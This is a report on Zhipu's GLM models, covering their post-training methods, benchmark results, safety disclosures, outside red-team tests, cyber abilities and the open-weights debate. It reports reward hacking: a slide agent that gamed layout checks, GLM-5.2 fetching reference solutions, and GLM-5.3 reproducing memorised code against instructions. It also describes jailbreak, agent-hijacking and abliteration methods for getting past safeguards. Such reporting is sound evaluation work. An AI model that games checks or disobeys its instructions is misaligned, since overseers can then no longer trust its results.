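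GLM-5 led GLM-4.7 by only 0.8 points on SWE-rebench, which the team cites as evidence that GLM-5 copes well with new problems. With five tries per issue, GLM-5 solved 50.0 percent and GLM-4.7 solved 56.3 percent. These percentages fit a set of 48 issues, so the gap is three issues, and the test is too small to rule out a real improvement. The improvement was clearer on Artificial Analysis's index of ten tests, where GLM-4.7 scored 42 and GLM-5 scored 50, becoming the first open model to reach that score. None of these results isolates the effect of post-training, because GLM-5 was also larger and had more pre-training.

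GLM-5 still struggled with long work in Zhipu's test of connected tasks. The agent had to make a series of changes to one project, each building on the last, so a clumsy early change could break tests several tasks later. GLM-5 completed 52.3 percent of the changes, compared with 61.6 percent for Opus 4.5.

### GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.4

Zhipu released four successors in nine months. GLM-5.1, which came out in April, was GLM-5 with further post-training. According to TechBriefly (2026), it could work on one coding task for up to eight hours, and it scored 58.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder judged it strong at coding but weaker at reasoning.

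Zhipu released GLM-5.2 to subscribers on 13 June and to the public four days later. The model could handle a million tokens at once, and Zhipu trained it on coding sessions of that length, using SAO instead of group comparisons. It scored 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 63.5 for GLM-5.1, according to Zhipu's figures in 凤凰网科技's *智谱AI开源GLM-5.2* (2026). Zhipu's post, *GLM-5.2*, puts it 1 percent behind Claude Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE, whose projects take an agent hours or tens of hours. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, thought it was a much bigger advance than the version number suggested. SAO may have contributed to the improvement, but Zhipu changed the context length and the training tasks at the same time and published no comparison at this scale.

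GLM-5.3, released in August, is the best evidence of what post-training can do, because it has the same base model as GLM-5.2. Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training.

| | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.2 | 81.0 | 85.0 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| DeepSWE | 66.9 | 46.2 | 58.0 | 69.7 | 72.7 |
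| AutomationBench | 48.2 | 26.2 | 41.0 | 46.2 | 45.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 62.5 | 54.7 | 57.9 | 63.9 | 64.5 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (rating) | 1,769 | 1,508 | 1,588 | 1,743 | 1,730 |

Artificial Analysis produced the ratings in the last row, so Zhipu's own claims aren't the only evidence of improvement. On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of 261 points means that graders would prefer GLM-5.3's work to GLM-5.2's about 82 percent of the time. Its 26-point lead over Claude Fable 5 means they would prefer its work only 54 percent of the time. The model's cybersecurity ability also grew faster than Zhipu expected.

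The card doesn't explain what the additional post-training involved. SemiAnalysis lists SAO and slime among the techniques behind the two models. The version of SAO it lists includes compaction, which shortens a session's history so that work can continue. It also cites Zhipu's claim that reinforcement learning for GLM-5.3 ran more than 2.3 times as fast. More training in the same time is a plausible source of the gains, but better tasks or new SFT data could have mattered as much.

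GLM-5.4 followed on 23 November and switched to a Loop Transformer, which runs a group of layers several times for each token. This gives the model the computation of a deeper network without adding parameters. 罗 (2026), in *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域*, reports Zhipu's claim that the change puts GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, at the level of a model with 2 to 3 trillion. According to 송 (2026), in *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐*, the only figures behind the claim come from a 30-billion-parameter model. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) notes that GLM-5.4 can also interpret images.

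When GLM-5.4 was released, only subscribers to Zhipu's coding plan could use it. Zhipu promised to publish the weights "after completing necessary safety hardening" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*). Until then, outsiders can't run the model themselves, and little is known about its post-training.

### Cheating in training and in tests

Zhipu has been fairly open about reward hacking in these models, including when it trained GLM-5 to make presentation slides. The agent writes each slide as an HTML page, and the reward depends partly on measurements of the displayed page, such as whether its contents fit. The agent learned to cut off overlong text or manipulate the spacing so that bad slides still met the measurements. The team changed the display program to prevent this. The share of pages with the correct proportions rose from 40 to 92 percent during training, and human judges preferred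 GLM-5's slides to GLM-4.5's in 67.5 percent of comparisons.

In coding, the problem grew as the agents became more capable. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* describes how GLM-5.2 took shortcuts to pass tests more often than GLM-5.1 did, for example by fetching the reference solution from GitHub. Zhipu added a filter in which fixed rules flag suspicious tool calls and a language model then checks whether each flagged call is a shortcut. If it is, the agent receives dummy data and the attempt continues. This removes the benefit of cheating without wasting the rest of a long attempt. But the language model checks only the calls that the rules flag, so a new kind of shortcut may get through.

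The filter evidently didn't remove the tendency, since the finished GLM-5.2 still cheated often in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. GLM-5.3 also cheated and violated instructions in tests by the security company Irregular, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

Zhipu took precautions against cheating in its own tests of GLM-5.3. In one cybersecurity test it removed the projects' Git history, and in three it restricted the agent to a short list of websites. In a test where the agent writes whole programs, Zhipu used rules and a language model to check for forbidden downloads. In two other tests, it replaced some of the benchmark's own checks with a language model's review because the original checks had rejected honest solutions. The change may well be justified, but Zhipu doesn't report in the model card how many attempts the old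 and new checks rejected.

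## What Zhipu has published about safety

Zhipu has tested its models for harmful behaviour since 2022, but it has published far less about safety than about mathematics, coding or pleasing users. It first checked GLM-130B's output for prejudice and insults. By 2026, GLM agents could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, and most of the detailed safety tests came from governments, a security company and a competitor.

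### From offensive text to a multiple-choice exam

Zeng and colleagues set out to train GLM-130B "with ethical concerns in mind", and they report that it was significantly less biased and toxic than other models of about its size. A typical bias test compares the probability a model gives to a sentence that repeats a stereotype with the probability it gives to nearly the same sentence about another group. In a toxicity test, the model continues a few words of text and a program rates how offensive the continuation is. GLM-130B was a base model, so its results reflect its pre-training rather than any later alignment. These tests also don't measure whether a model would help somebody do harm, though this was not a pressing concern for GLM-130B because it couldn't reliably follow simple requests, such as explaining the moon landing to a child.

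Zhipu made safety part of preference training for its chat models. Annotators for *ChatGLM-RLHF* considered both safety and helpfulness when choosing the better of two answers, and safety was one of several criteria for GLM-4.5. If a single score covers both safety and helpfulness, training can favour a dangerous answer. For example, useful detail might add 1.0 to the answer's score while danger subtracts only 0.6. The developer would see only that the reward had increased.

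Zhipu published a separate safety score for GLM-4.5, measured with SafetyBench, a test that Tsinghua researchers, including Tang Jie, released in 2023. SafetyBench has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in seven categories: offensiveness, unfairness and bias, physical health, mental health, illegal activities, ethics and morality, and privacy and property. Here is an invented question in the same format, with C as the correct answer: "What should you do with a payslip that a colleague has left on the shared printer? (A) Photograph it, (B) read it out at lunch, (C) give it back unread, or (D) pin it to the noticeboard."

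GLM-4.5 averaged 89.9 percent across seven categories. It scored lowest on unfairness and bias, at 77.4 percent, and averaged about 92 percent on the other six. Some of that gap may exist because people disagree more about which remarks are unfair than about whether mixing bleach with ammonia is dangerous.

A high SafetyBench score shows that a model can recognise the safe option in a list, but not that it will refuse a harmful request. People who want help with something harmful may ask for it directly, invent a respectable reason or spread the request over several messages, and training a model to be helpful can make it more likely to comply. An agent may never receive a single request that is recognisably harmful, because an attack on a company's network consists of steps such as listing machines, reading files and writing scripts, which administrators also carry out every day. AlignBench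 had rejected multiple-choice exams as a test of helpfulness for a similar reason. The SafetyBench questions had also been public for almost two years when GLM-4.5 came out, so some may have been in its training data.

### Promises made in Seoul

Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the only company from mainland China among the first 16 signatories. The signatories promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, to explain how they would keep risks below it, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't. They also promised to publish a safety framework with these details by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

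Such a framework from Zhipu is hard to find, as is a system card, the long safety report that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their major models. Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists scores for finding and exploiting software flaws but no results on refusals or misuse. Zhipu may have unpublished internal rules, and its handling of GLM-5.3 suggests that it has at least some process for deciding when a model is risky. But Zhipu promised to make the rules public, and on the available evidence it hasn't done so.

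The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies for its AI Safety Index. Zhipu received an F in July 2025 and a D that December, the same overall grade as Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. Much of the grade depends on what companies publish about matters such as risk thresholds, tests for dangerous abilities and whistleblower protections, and Zhipu had published little of this kind. In the July edition, the institute noted that voluntary self-governance is less prominent in Chinese corporate culture and that China already regulates AI by law. The low grades are therefore better evidence of missing documents than of unusually dangerous models.

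### GLM-5.2 under test

The most complete outside test of a GLM model's safeguards is *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI models. CAISI could not compare its results with Zhipu's because Zhipu had reported no scores for GLM-5.2 on safeguards, resistance to attacks or cybersecurity skills.

CAISI first tested GLM-5.2 on 30 requests with clearly malicious purposes, such as sabotage or evading a network's defences. The model refused most of them. It also refused most of them when CAISI used a public jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals, even though CAISI had picked the most effective of 30 jailbreaks for this model. The jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed. CAISI measured detail because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then write nothing useful.

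As an agent, however, GLM-5.2 never refused any of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, in sessions of up to 300 turns. In these tasks, a model receives a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and has to turn it into a working attack. The tasks stated no criminal purpose, and security researchers do the same work legitimately, so a model that always refused it would be of little use to them. But an attacker can get the same help by not mentioning the motive. SafetyBench couldn't have predicted this difference, since it has no tasks in which the model acts.

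In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so its results don't measure how useful the answers would be.

GLM-5.2 did well against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. CAISI planted such instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. For each situation it used the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, and none of them worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI also ran a program that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more attempts than other open models but fewer than closed American ones. Zhipu hadn't described any training against such attacks, so it isn't clear what made the model robust.

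CAISI tested the American models in its comparison as the public gets them, with the companies' own filters running. It ran GLM-5.2 from the downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters that Zhipu's service might apply, so customers of that service may have seen more refusals. For someone who downloads the model, the results probably overstate the protection, because users can remove refusals from open weights altogether. One method, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it. CAISI didn't test a model altered in this way, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

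CAISI's tests also didn't cover deception, such as whether a model would lie to its user about what it had done.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 had security researchers worried that advanced hacking ability was becoming much cheaper and easier to get. When Zhipu later announced GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

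The table gives Zhipu's results. Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, is a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. CyberGym tests whether a model can find and confirm known flaws, and the other tests require working attacks.

| | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
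| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 2 hours | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 6 hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 led on CyberGym by about ten of 1,507 tasks in a single run, so the two models effectively tied. GLM-5.3 was still well behind Mythos 5 at building attacks, but it more than doubled its predecessor's scores. Outside evidence supports Zhipu's figures. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, close to Zhipu's 24.4 percent. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploit code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

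On the model card, Zhipu calls this ability "emergent", which is only partly right. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu trained the model specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* distinguishes this intended skill from exploiting flaws, at which the model improved much more than Zhipu had planned. The two skills are hard to separate in training because, to prove that a flaw is real, a model usually has to write an input that triggers it, which is also the first step of an attack.

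Zhipu described three kinds of protection for GLM-5.3: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. It also reserved the most sensitive functions for verified users. The screening, monitoring and user checks work only where Zhipu, or another company that installs them, runs the model. People who download the weights get only the training to reject malicious tasks, and they can remove it.

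Zhipu released the weights on 28 August. According to *GLM-5.3*, a Chinese news report, the licence allows modification and commercial use, but companies with yearly revenue of more than $10 billion must pass a security review before they offer the model to others as a service. This requirement applies to the largest cloud providers, which have their own security teams, but not to a small group of criminals. Zhipu said it had used the two weeks for a comprehensive safety evaluation, but the model card doesn't include the results.

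### What testers found after the release

A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which had an interest in this result because it competes with Zhipu and had chosen to restrict its own strongest cybersecurity model. However, anyone can download GLM-5.3 and check the figures for that model.

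Irregular, a security company with no model of its own to sell, came to a similar conclusion. It tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, in which an agent has to choose a route into a network, move between machines and recover when a step fails. According to Pogorelec, the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. In those three, it used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, controlled remote desktops automatically and repaired its own scripts when they broke. "At least once" may mean one success in many attempts, so the result shows that the model can complete these attacks, but not how reliably. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

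Irregular's other tests give reason to doubt the capability scores. Its researchers hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs they examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, and comparing the two versions helped it see what had changed. No rule forbade this, and closed models do it too. But some of a model's apparent skill at finding flaws may therefore not carry over to private code it has never seen. Zhipu's precautions against cheating on CyberGym can't prevent this kind of recall.

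Irregular then explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to write out code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. The researchers interpret this as reward hacking, which Zhipu had also seen during training. Of the published tests, this one comes closest to showing dangerous behaviour that no user asked for. The rule concerned a test and breaking it harmed nobody, but a company that lets an agent into its systems relies on the agent to obey such rules. Irregular advises companies to test how well a model follows restrictions before giving it wider access.

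### For and against open weights

Zhipu defended releasing the weights as a help to defenders, writing that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces." It argued that attackers can already study open-source software, while many of the volunteers who maintain it have no access to models like Mythos 5. Zhipu therefore offered to scan such projects for free. It said its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) puts 1,097 of these at medium to high severity, whereas Axios describes more than 1,000 as critical or high. The difference matters because a medium flaw often can't give an attacker control of a machine.

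The best example of the benefit is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The company turned to GLM-5.2 after the safeguards on American models blocked the work, because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder.

Open weights also let CAISI and Irregular test GLM models without asking Zhipu for permission or special access, which partly makes up for how little Zhipu itself has published about safety. To measure the full abilities of closed American models, by contrast, CAISI needed versions with the companies' filters switched off.

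The main argument against releasing the weights is that nobody can reverse it. If criminals use a closed model, its developer can block accounts, add filters or withdraw the model. Zhipu acknowledged that it can't control how people change or use GLM-5.3 once they have the weights. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models that compete with open ones, but its own agents had just shown what a capable system can do to another company's network.

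Early tests of Kimi K3, another open model, were more reassuring. American and British government testers found that it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of break-in, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. These results are less reassuring about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench in Zhipu's comparison, while Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent.

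The danger an open release adds depends on how soon attackers would have had similar help anyway. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This lag gives defenders with early access to closed models time to find and repair flaws before attackers can run a comparable model without restrictions. Two weeks of extra testing add little to that time, and many organisations take longer than two weeks to install a single security update.

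## What Zhipu took from Western recipes and what it changed

American laboratories had published most of the steps in Zhipu's early post-training before Zhipu used them. OpenAI's *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) described training one model to estimate whether another's solution was right. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, whose three stages Tang later presented in his talks. It built on two OpenAI papers, from 2019 and 2020, on continuing text in a given style and writing summaries.

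Also in 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google published STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own reasoning when that reasoning reaches the right answer. That year Anthropic published a paper on using human comparisons of responses to train a chatbot to be helpful and harmless, and another, *Constitutional AI*, in which a model did part of the comparing. Stanford's DPO, MT-Bench (mainly from Berkeley) and Meta's *Llama 2* came out within two months of one another in 2023. Zhipu later borrowed mostly from DeepSeek.

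| Step | Published source | What Zhipu kept | What Zhipu changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, reward model, PPO | OpenAI, 2020 for summaries, 2022 for an assistant | order of stages, reward-model loss, KL penalty | pairs in place of rankings, balanced lengths, a reference answer's score subtracted |
| Imitation loss during PPO | InstructGPT, 2022 | a second loss against forgetting | human-written task examples in place of pre-training text |
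| Rejection sampling | STaR, 2022, for reasoning; Llama 2, 2023, for chat | fine-tuning on the best samples before preference training | a critic with an answer key as the filter, DPO as the next stage |
| AI feedback | Constitutional AI, 2022 | a model's verdicts in place of people's | correctness judged, not harmlessness |
| Mathematics verifier | OpenAI, 2021 | a trained model that grades solutions | an answer key, written analyses, use in training only |
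| DPO | Stanford, 2023 | the loss | pairs chosen by a reward model or critic, an imitation loss for mathematics |
| Model judge | MT-Bench, 2023 | GPT-4 explains and grades from 1 to 10 | Chinese questions, a reference for each, criteria by task |
| Group-wise optimization | DeepSeek, 2024 | the group's average as the baseline | no KL penalty, later single attempts with a value model |
| Sparse attention | DeepSeek, 2025 | 2,048 selected tokens | a selection routine that gives the same result every time |

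### Comparisons and reward models

Zhipu kept InstructGPT's reward-model loss but collected the data differently. OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, while Zhipu's annotators compared two. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so OpenAI's 33,000 prompts yielded between 198,000 and 1.19 million comparisons, against Zhipu's 221,866. But many pairs in a ranking follow from the others, since anyone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, and identifying one order takes about 18.5 yes-or-no choices, roughly half the number of pairs (36). Four answers take about 4.6 choices, compared with 6 pairs. By this count, OpenAI had the equivalent of 150,000 to 610,000 separate choices, so the two datasets were broadly similar in size.

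Separate pairs can also contradict one another: if annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits. In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) removed such cycles, along with ties. OpenAI's format made cycles impossible within a ranking, but that doesn't mean its annotators were more consistent.

OpenAI's reward models predicted their annotators' choices 72.4 percent of the time, and 69.6 percent for annotators whose choices they hadn't trained on. Zhipu's best reached 65 percent and Meta's about 64. Meta had collected over 1.4 million comparisons, six times as many as Zhipu, so more data would probably not have helped Zhipu much. Zhipu's lower accuracy than OpenAI's is more likely explained by how close the answers were. Meta's helpfulness model was right in about 81 percent of pairs where the annotator found one answer significantly better, but in only 55 percent where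 the difference was negligible. A ranking of nine answers, like OpenAI's, includes easy pairs such as the best against the worst, so OpenAI's test was probably easier than Zhipu's.

OpenAI also reported that two of its annotators agreed 72.6 percent of the time. Their disagreement limits how accurate a reward model can be. Suppose annotators choose the generally preferred answer with the same probability $p$ on every pair. Two of them then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which gives a $p$ of about 84 percent, and a perfect reward model would score 84 percent. If annotators are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, no reward model could beat 73 percent, and OpenAI's had already reached that limit. Hou and colleagues give no agreement rate, so it is unclear how far Zhipu's 65 percent was from the limit.

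Anthropic and Meta separated helpfulness from safety more carefully than Zhipu did. Anthropic collected helpfulness and safety comparisons in separate conversations, and Meta trained a reward model for each. If a prompt was potentially unsafe, or an answer's safety score fell below a threshold, Meta used only the safety score in training. This kept helpfulness from outweighing danger, which can happen with Zhipu's single score. OpenAI made a cruder compromise by having annotators put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

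OpenAI measured a larger benefit. Annotators preferred InstructGPT to an SFT model of the same size in 73.4 percent of cases. The figure for Zhipu's PPO model is 57.5 percent counting ties as half a win, or 67 percent excluding ties. The comparison is loose because the prompts, languages and rules for ties all differed.

Zhipu's belief that real users' prompts matter most also has an American precedent, supported by an experiment. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on T0 and FLAN, two collections of language-research tasks rewritten as instructions. Annotators preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 79 and 78 percent of the time, respectively. Ouyang and colleagues point out that such collections favour tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up about 18 percent of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming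 made up 57 percent. The paper came out in March 2022, two months before Zhipu's researchers began pre-training GLM-130B on data that included similar collections.

A company like Zhipu could use the recipe because it needs little computing power. Training the 32-billion-parameter ChatGLM with PPO took two to three days on eight or sixteen servers, each with eight A100 chips. That is at most about 9,200 chip-hours, compared with over a million for pre-training GLM-130B.

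### Subtracting a reference reward

Hou and colleagues write in their abstract that they faced "several unprecedented challenges". One of these, that reward scores vary from prompt to prompt, was already known. They addressed it by subtracting the score of a reference answer, a solution that was also mostly known.

InstructGPT had a simple version of this, shifting all scores by one constant, which doesn't correct for differences between prompts. A much closer precedent is self-critical sequence training, which IBM researchers published in 2016 for image captioning. It generates a second caption for each image by always choosing the most likely word, then subtracts that caption's score from the first's. ReMax, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, applied the same idea to chat models in October 2023, six months before *ChatGLM-RLHF*. Shen and colleagues published their contrastive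 rewards three weeks before *ChatGLM-RLHF*, which credits only Wu and colleagues, one of several predecessors.

Zhipu's version differs in one practical respect: it generates the reference once, before training, while the IBM method and ReMax generate it with the current model. Suppose the model's answers to a prompt score 1.0 on average at first and 1.8 later. A reference from the current model would rise too, keeping the difference near zero. Zhipu's reference stays at about 1.0, so a typical answer now gets a reward of +0.8, which the value model has to learn to predict. The change was a small contribution but a sensible engineering choice, because it avoided generating a second answer to every prompt during PPO, when generation was already the slowest part.

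### Forgetting and the alignment tax

Hou and colleagues also write that capability forgetting "gets little attention in previous studies". As a general claim this is wrong. Two years earlier, Ouyang and colleagues had found that preference training made GPT-3 worse at reading comprehension, at choosing sensible endings to passages and at translating French into English. They called this an "alignment tax" and presented a remedy, which was to add the following term to the quantity that PPO maximises:

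$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is ordinary text from pre-training. Zhipu's term has the same form but uses human-written answers.

OpenAI provided evidence missing from Zhipu's paper. It trained models with and without the extra term and found that the term greatly reduced the loss of abilities, while annotators liked the answers from both kinds about equally well. It also tried a KL penalty 100 times its usual size, which didn't fully restore the lost abilities. Zhipu could have cited that result to support its view that a KL penalty is not enough.

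OpenAI measured forgetting on public research tests, while Zhipu's examples came from a product, a chatbot that forgot its name and produced broken JSON. OpenAI's remedy of mixing in pre-training text might have preserved the chatbot's ability to write valid JSON, which is common in web text, but not its name, because pre-training text contains hardly any passages in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGLM. Zhipu had to train on examples of that answer to preserve it.

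### Critics, judges and preference pairs

In *Constitutional AI*, a model chose the less harmful of two answers using written principles, and people still judged helpfulness. Zhipu nearly reversed this division, using a critic model to judge mathematics while annotators considered safety as part of their overall preference. Anthropic's model also criticised and rewrote its own answers, and training used the revised versions. Despite the name "Self-Critique", the model in *ChatGLM-Math* did not receive its critic's comments.

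Math-Critique, which grades mathematics, is closer to OpenAI's 2021 verifier. That verifier was trained on solutions that a program had labelled by their final answers, but it judged new solutions without an answer key. OpenAI could therefore use it on new questions by generating 100 solutions and submitting the one with the highest score. With the verifier's help, a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed a fine-tuned one with 175 billion. Math-Critique grades more accurately because it has the answer key, but its need for the key means that it can only improve the training data and can't choose among answers to a user's new problem.

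Hou and colleagues correctly present their use of a reward model to pick DPO pairs as a departure from Stanford's method. But Google's SLiC-HF had already built pairs this way in May 2023, the month Stanford published DPO. SLiC-HF used a different loss, but like Zhipu's method, it included an imitation term.

In mathematics, Zhipu has a better claim to have come first. *ChatGLM-Math*, released on 3 April 2024, combined DPO on right and wrong solutions with an imitation loss on the right one. On 30 April, researchers at Meta and New York University published almost the same combination in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. Meta then used an imitation term with a weight of 0.2 when training Llama 3, and cited that paper. The two groups may well have had the idea independently.

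AlignBench extended MT-Bench's method of grading against reference answers. The Berkeley group had found that GPT-4 misgraded 14 of 20 answers to mathematics questions with the default instructions, but only 3 when it first solved the problem and then used its solution as a reference. AlignBench applied this method to every category and had people correct the references.

### Debts to DeepSeek and other Chinese groups

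By 2025, the methods that mattered most to Zhipu came from other Chinese developers. GLM-4.5's training combined DeepSeek's GRPO and the POLARIS temperature rule with the token-weighted loss from *DAPO*, a paper by ByteDance and Tsinghua. The higher clipping limit in Zhipu's public examples also appeared in *DAPO*. The automatic step labels in *Does RLHF Scale?* follow Math-Shepherd, which researchers at Peking University and DeepSeek published in December 2023. Zhipu used the Chinese versions of these methods, though some have Western roots. GRPO, for example, keeps the clipping from OpenAI's PPO.

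GLM-5 also adopted part of DeepSeek's architecture. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek's sparse attention, released in September 2025, first uses a small component to score the earlier tokens, then applies full attention only to the 2,048 highest-scoring ones, which make up 1.6 percent of the text after 128,000 tokens. Zhipu contributed the consistent selection routine that made this work in reinforcement learning.

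The last stage of GLM-5's training has both Western and Chinese origins. Two papers from June 2023 aimed to train small models from large ones by having the large model, or teacher, score text that the small one wrote. One paper came from Google and the other, MiniLLM, from Tsinghua and Microsoft. Minlie Huang of Tsinghua co-wrote both MiniLLM and *ChatGLM-RLHF*. Zhipu replaced the large teacher with versions of GLM-5 from earlier training stages.

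### Influence in the other direction

AlignBench influenced work mainly in China. DeepSeek reported scores on it in January 2024, about five weeks after the paper appeared, and both *YuLan* and *COIG-P* are Chinese projects. That focus is natural for a Chinese-language test, and developers elsewhere had MT-Bench.

Zhipu's training software, slime, has spread further abroad. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI used it for RLVE, a project that trains models on 400 kinds of automatically generated, checkable problems. The American start-up RadixArk built its own training software, Miles, from a copy of slime. *WebAgent-R1*, by a team led from the University of Virginia and Amazon, also drew on WebRL, simplifying its method.

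The models themselves have probably had the most influence. The American chip company Cerebras began offering GLM-4.6 in late 2025, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. These cases show demand for GLM more than acceptance of Zhipu's recipes, since people can use a model without adopting the methods that trained it.

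### What the university link explains

*ChatGLM-RLHF* has eleven authors, of whom seven list Zhipu as an affiliation, nine list Tsinghua and five list both. Students need publications under their own names, and reviewers expect a described method, a comparison and usually an ablation. These incentives explain much of the speed and detail of Zhipu's published research. They may also explain why *T1*, *WebRL* and the SAO paper, all with student authors, test their parts separately, while the big reports on GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 cover much more and often report no test of a choice.

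A company doesn't need ties to a university to be open about how it trains its models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, yet in its January 2025 paper on R1 it named the training algorithm, described the rewards and included a section on methods that had failed. A revised version passed peer review at *Nature* that September, and the journal published the reviewers' reports. Zhipu has published nothing comparable on a flagship model. Both companies release weights and want outside developers to build on them, which probably explains their openness better than any tie to a university.

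American companies, by contrast, have come to disclose less about training. Ouyang and colleagues gave the size of each dataset, how often annotators agreed and the exact training objective. A year later, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and training method from its report, citing competition and safety. Anthropic publicly released its helpful-and-harmless comparisons in 2022, whereas Zhipu doesn't appear to have released the 221,866 comparisons behind ChatGLM. But neither American company now explains its post-training in as much detail as *GLM-5* does, so engineers who want to build a model learn more from Zhipu. OpenAI and Anthropic still publish far more about how their models behave in safety tests, which is more useful to customers worried about misuse.

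### Accusations of distillation

Zhipu has disclosed some of its use of American models, including GPT-4's grades for CritiqueLLM and o3's help with search questions. In September 2026, American agencies accused it of taking much more. According to a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of the year. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) specifies Claude Opus 4.8 and gives the purpose as chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes before its answer.

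Anthropic has made a similar accusation. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax but not Zhipu. CyberScoop reports that in a report that September, Anthropic included Zhipu among seven Chinese laboratories that it said had distilled Claude since February. Anthropic competes with all of them and has an interest in the accusation, but it also has the records of who used Claude.

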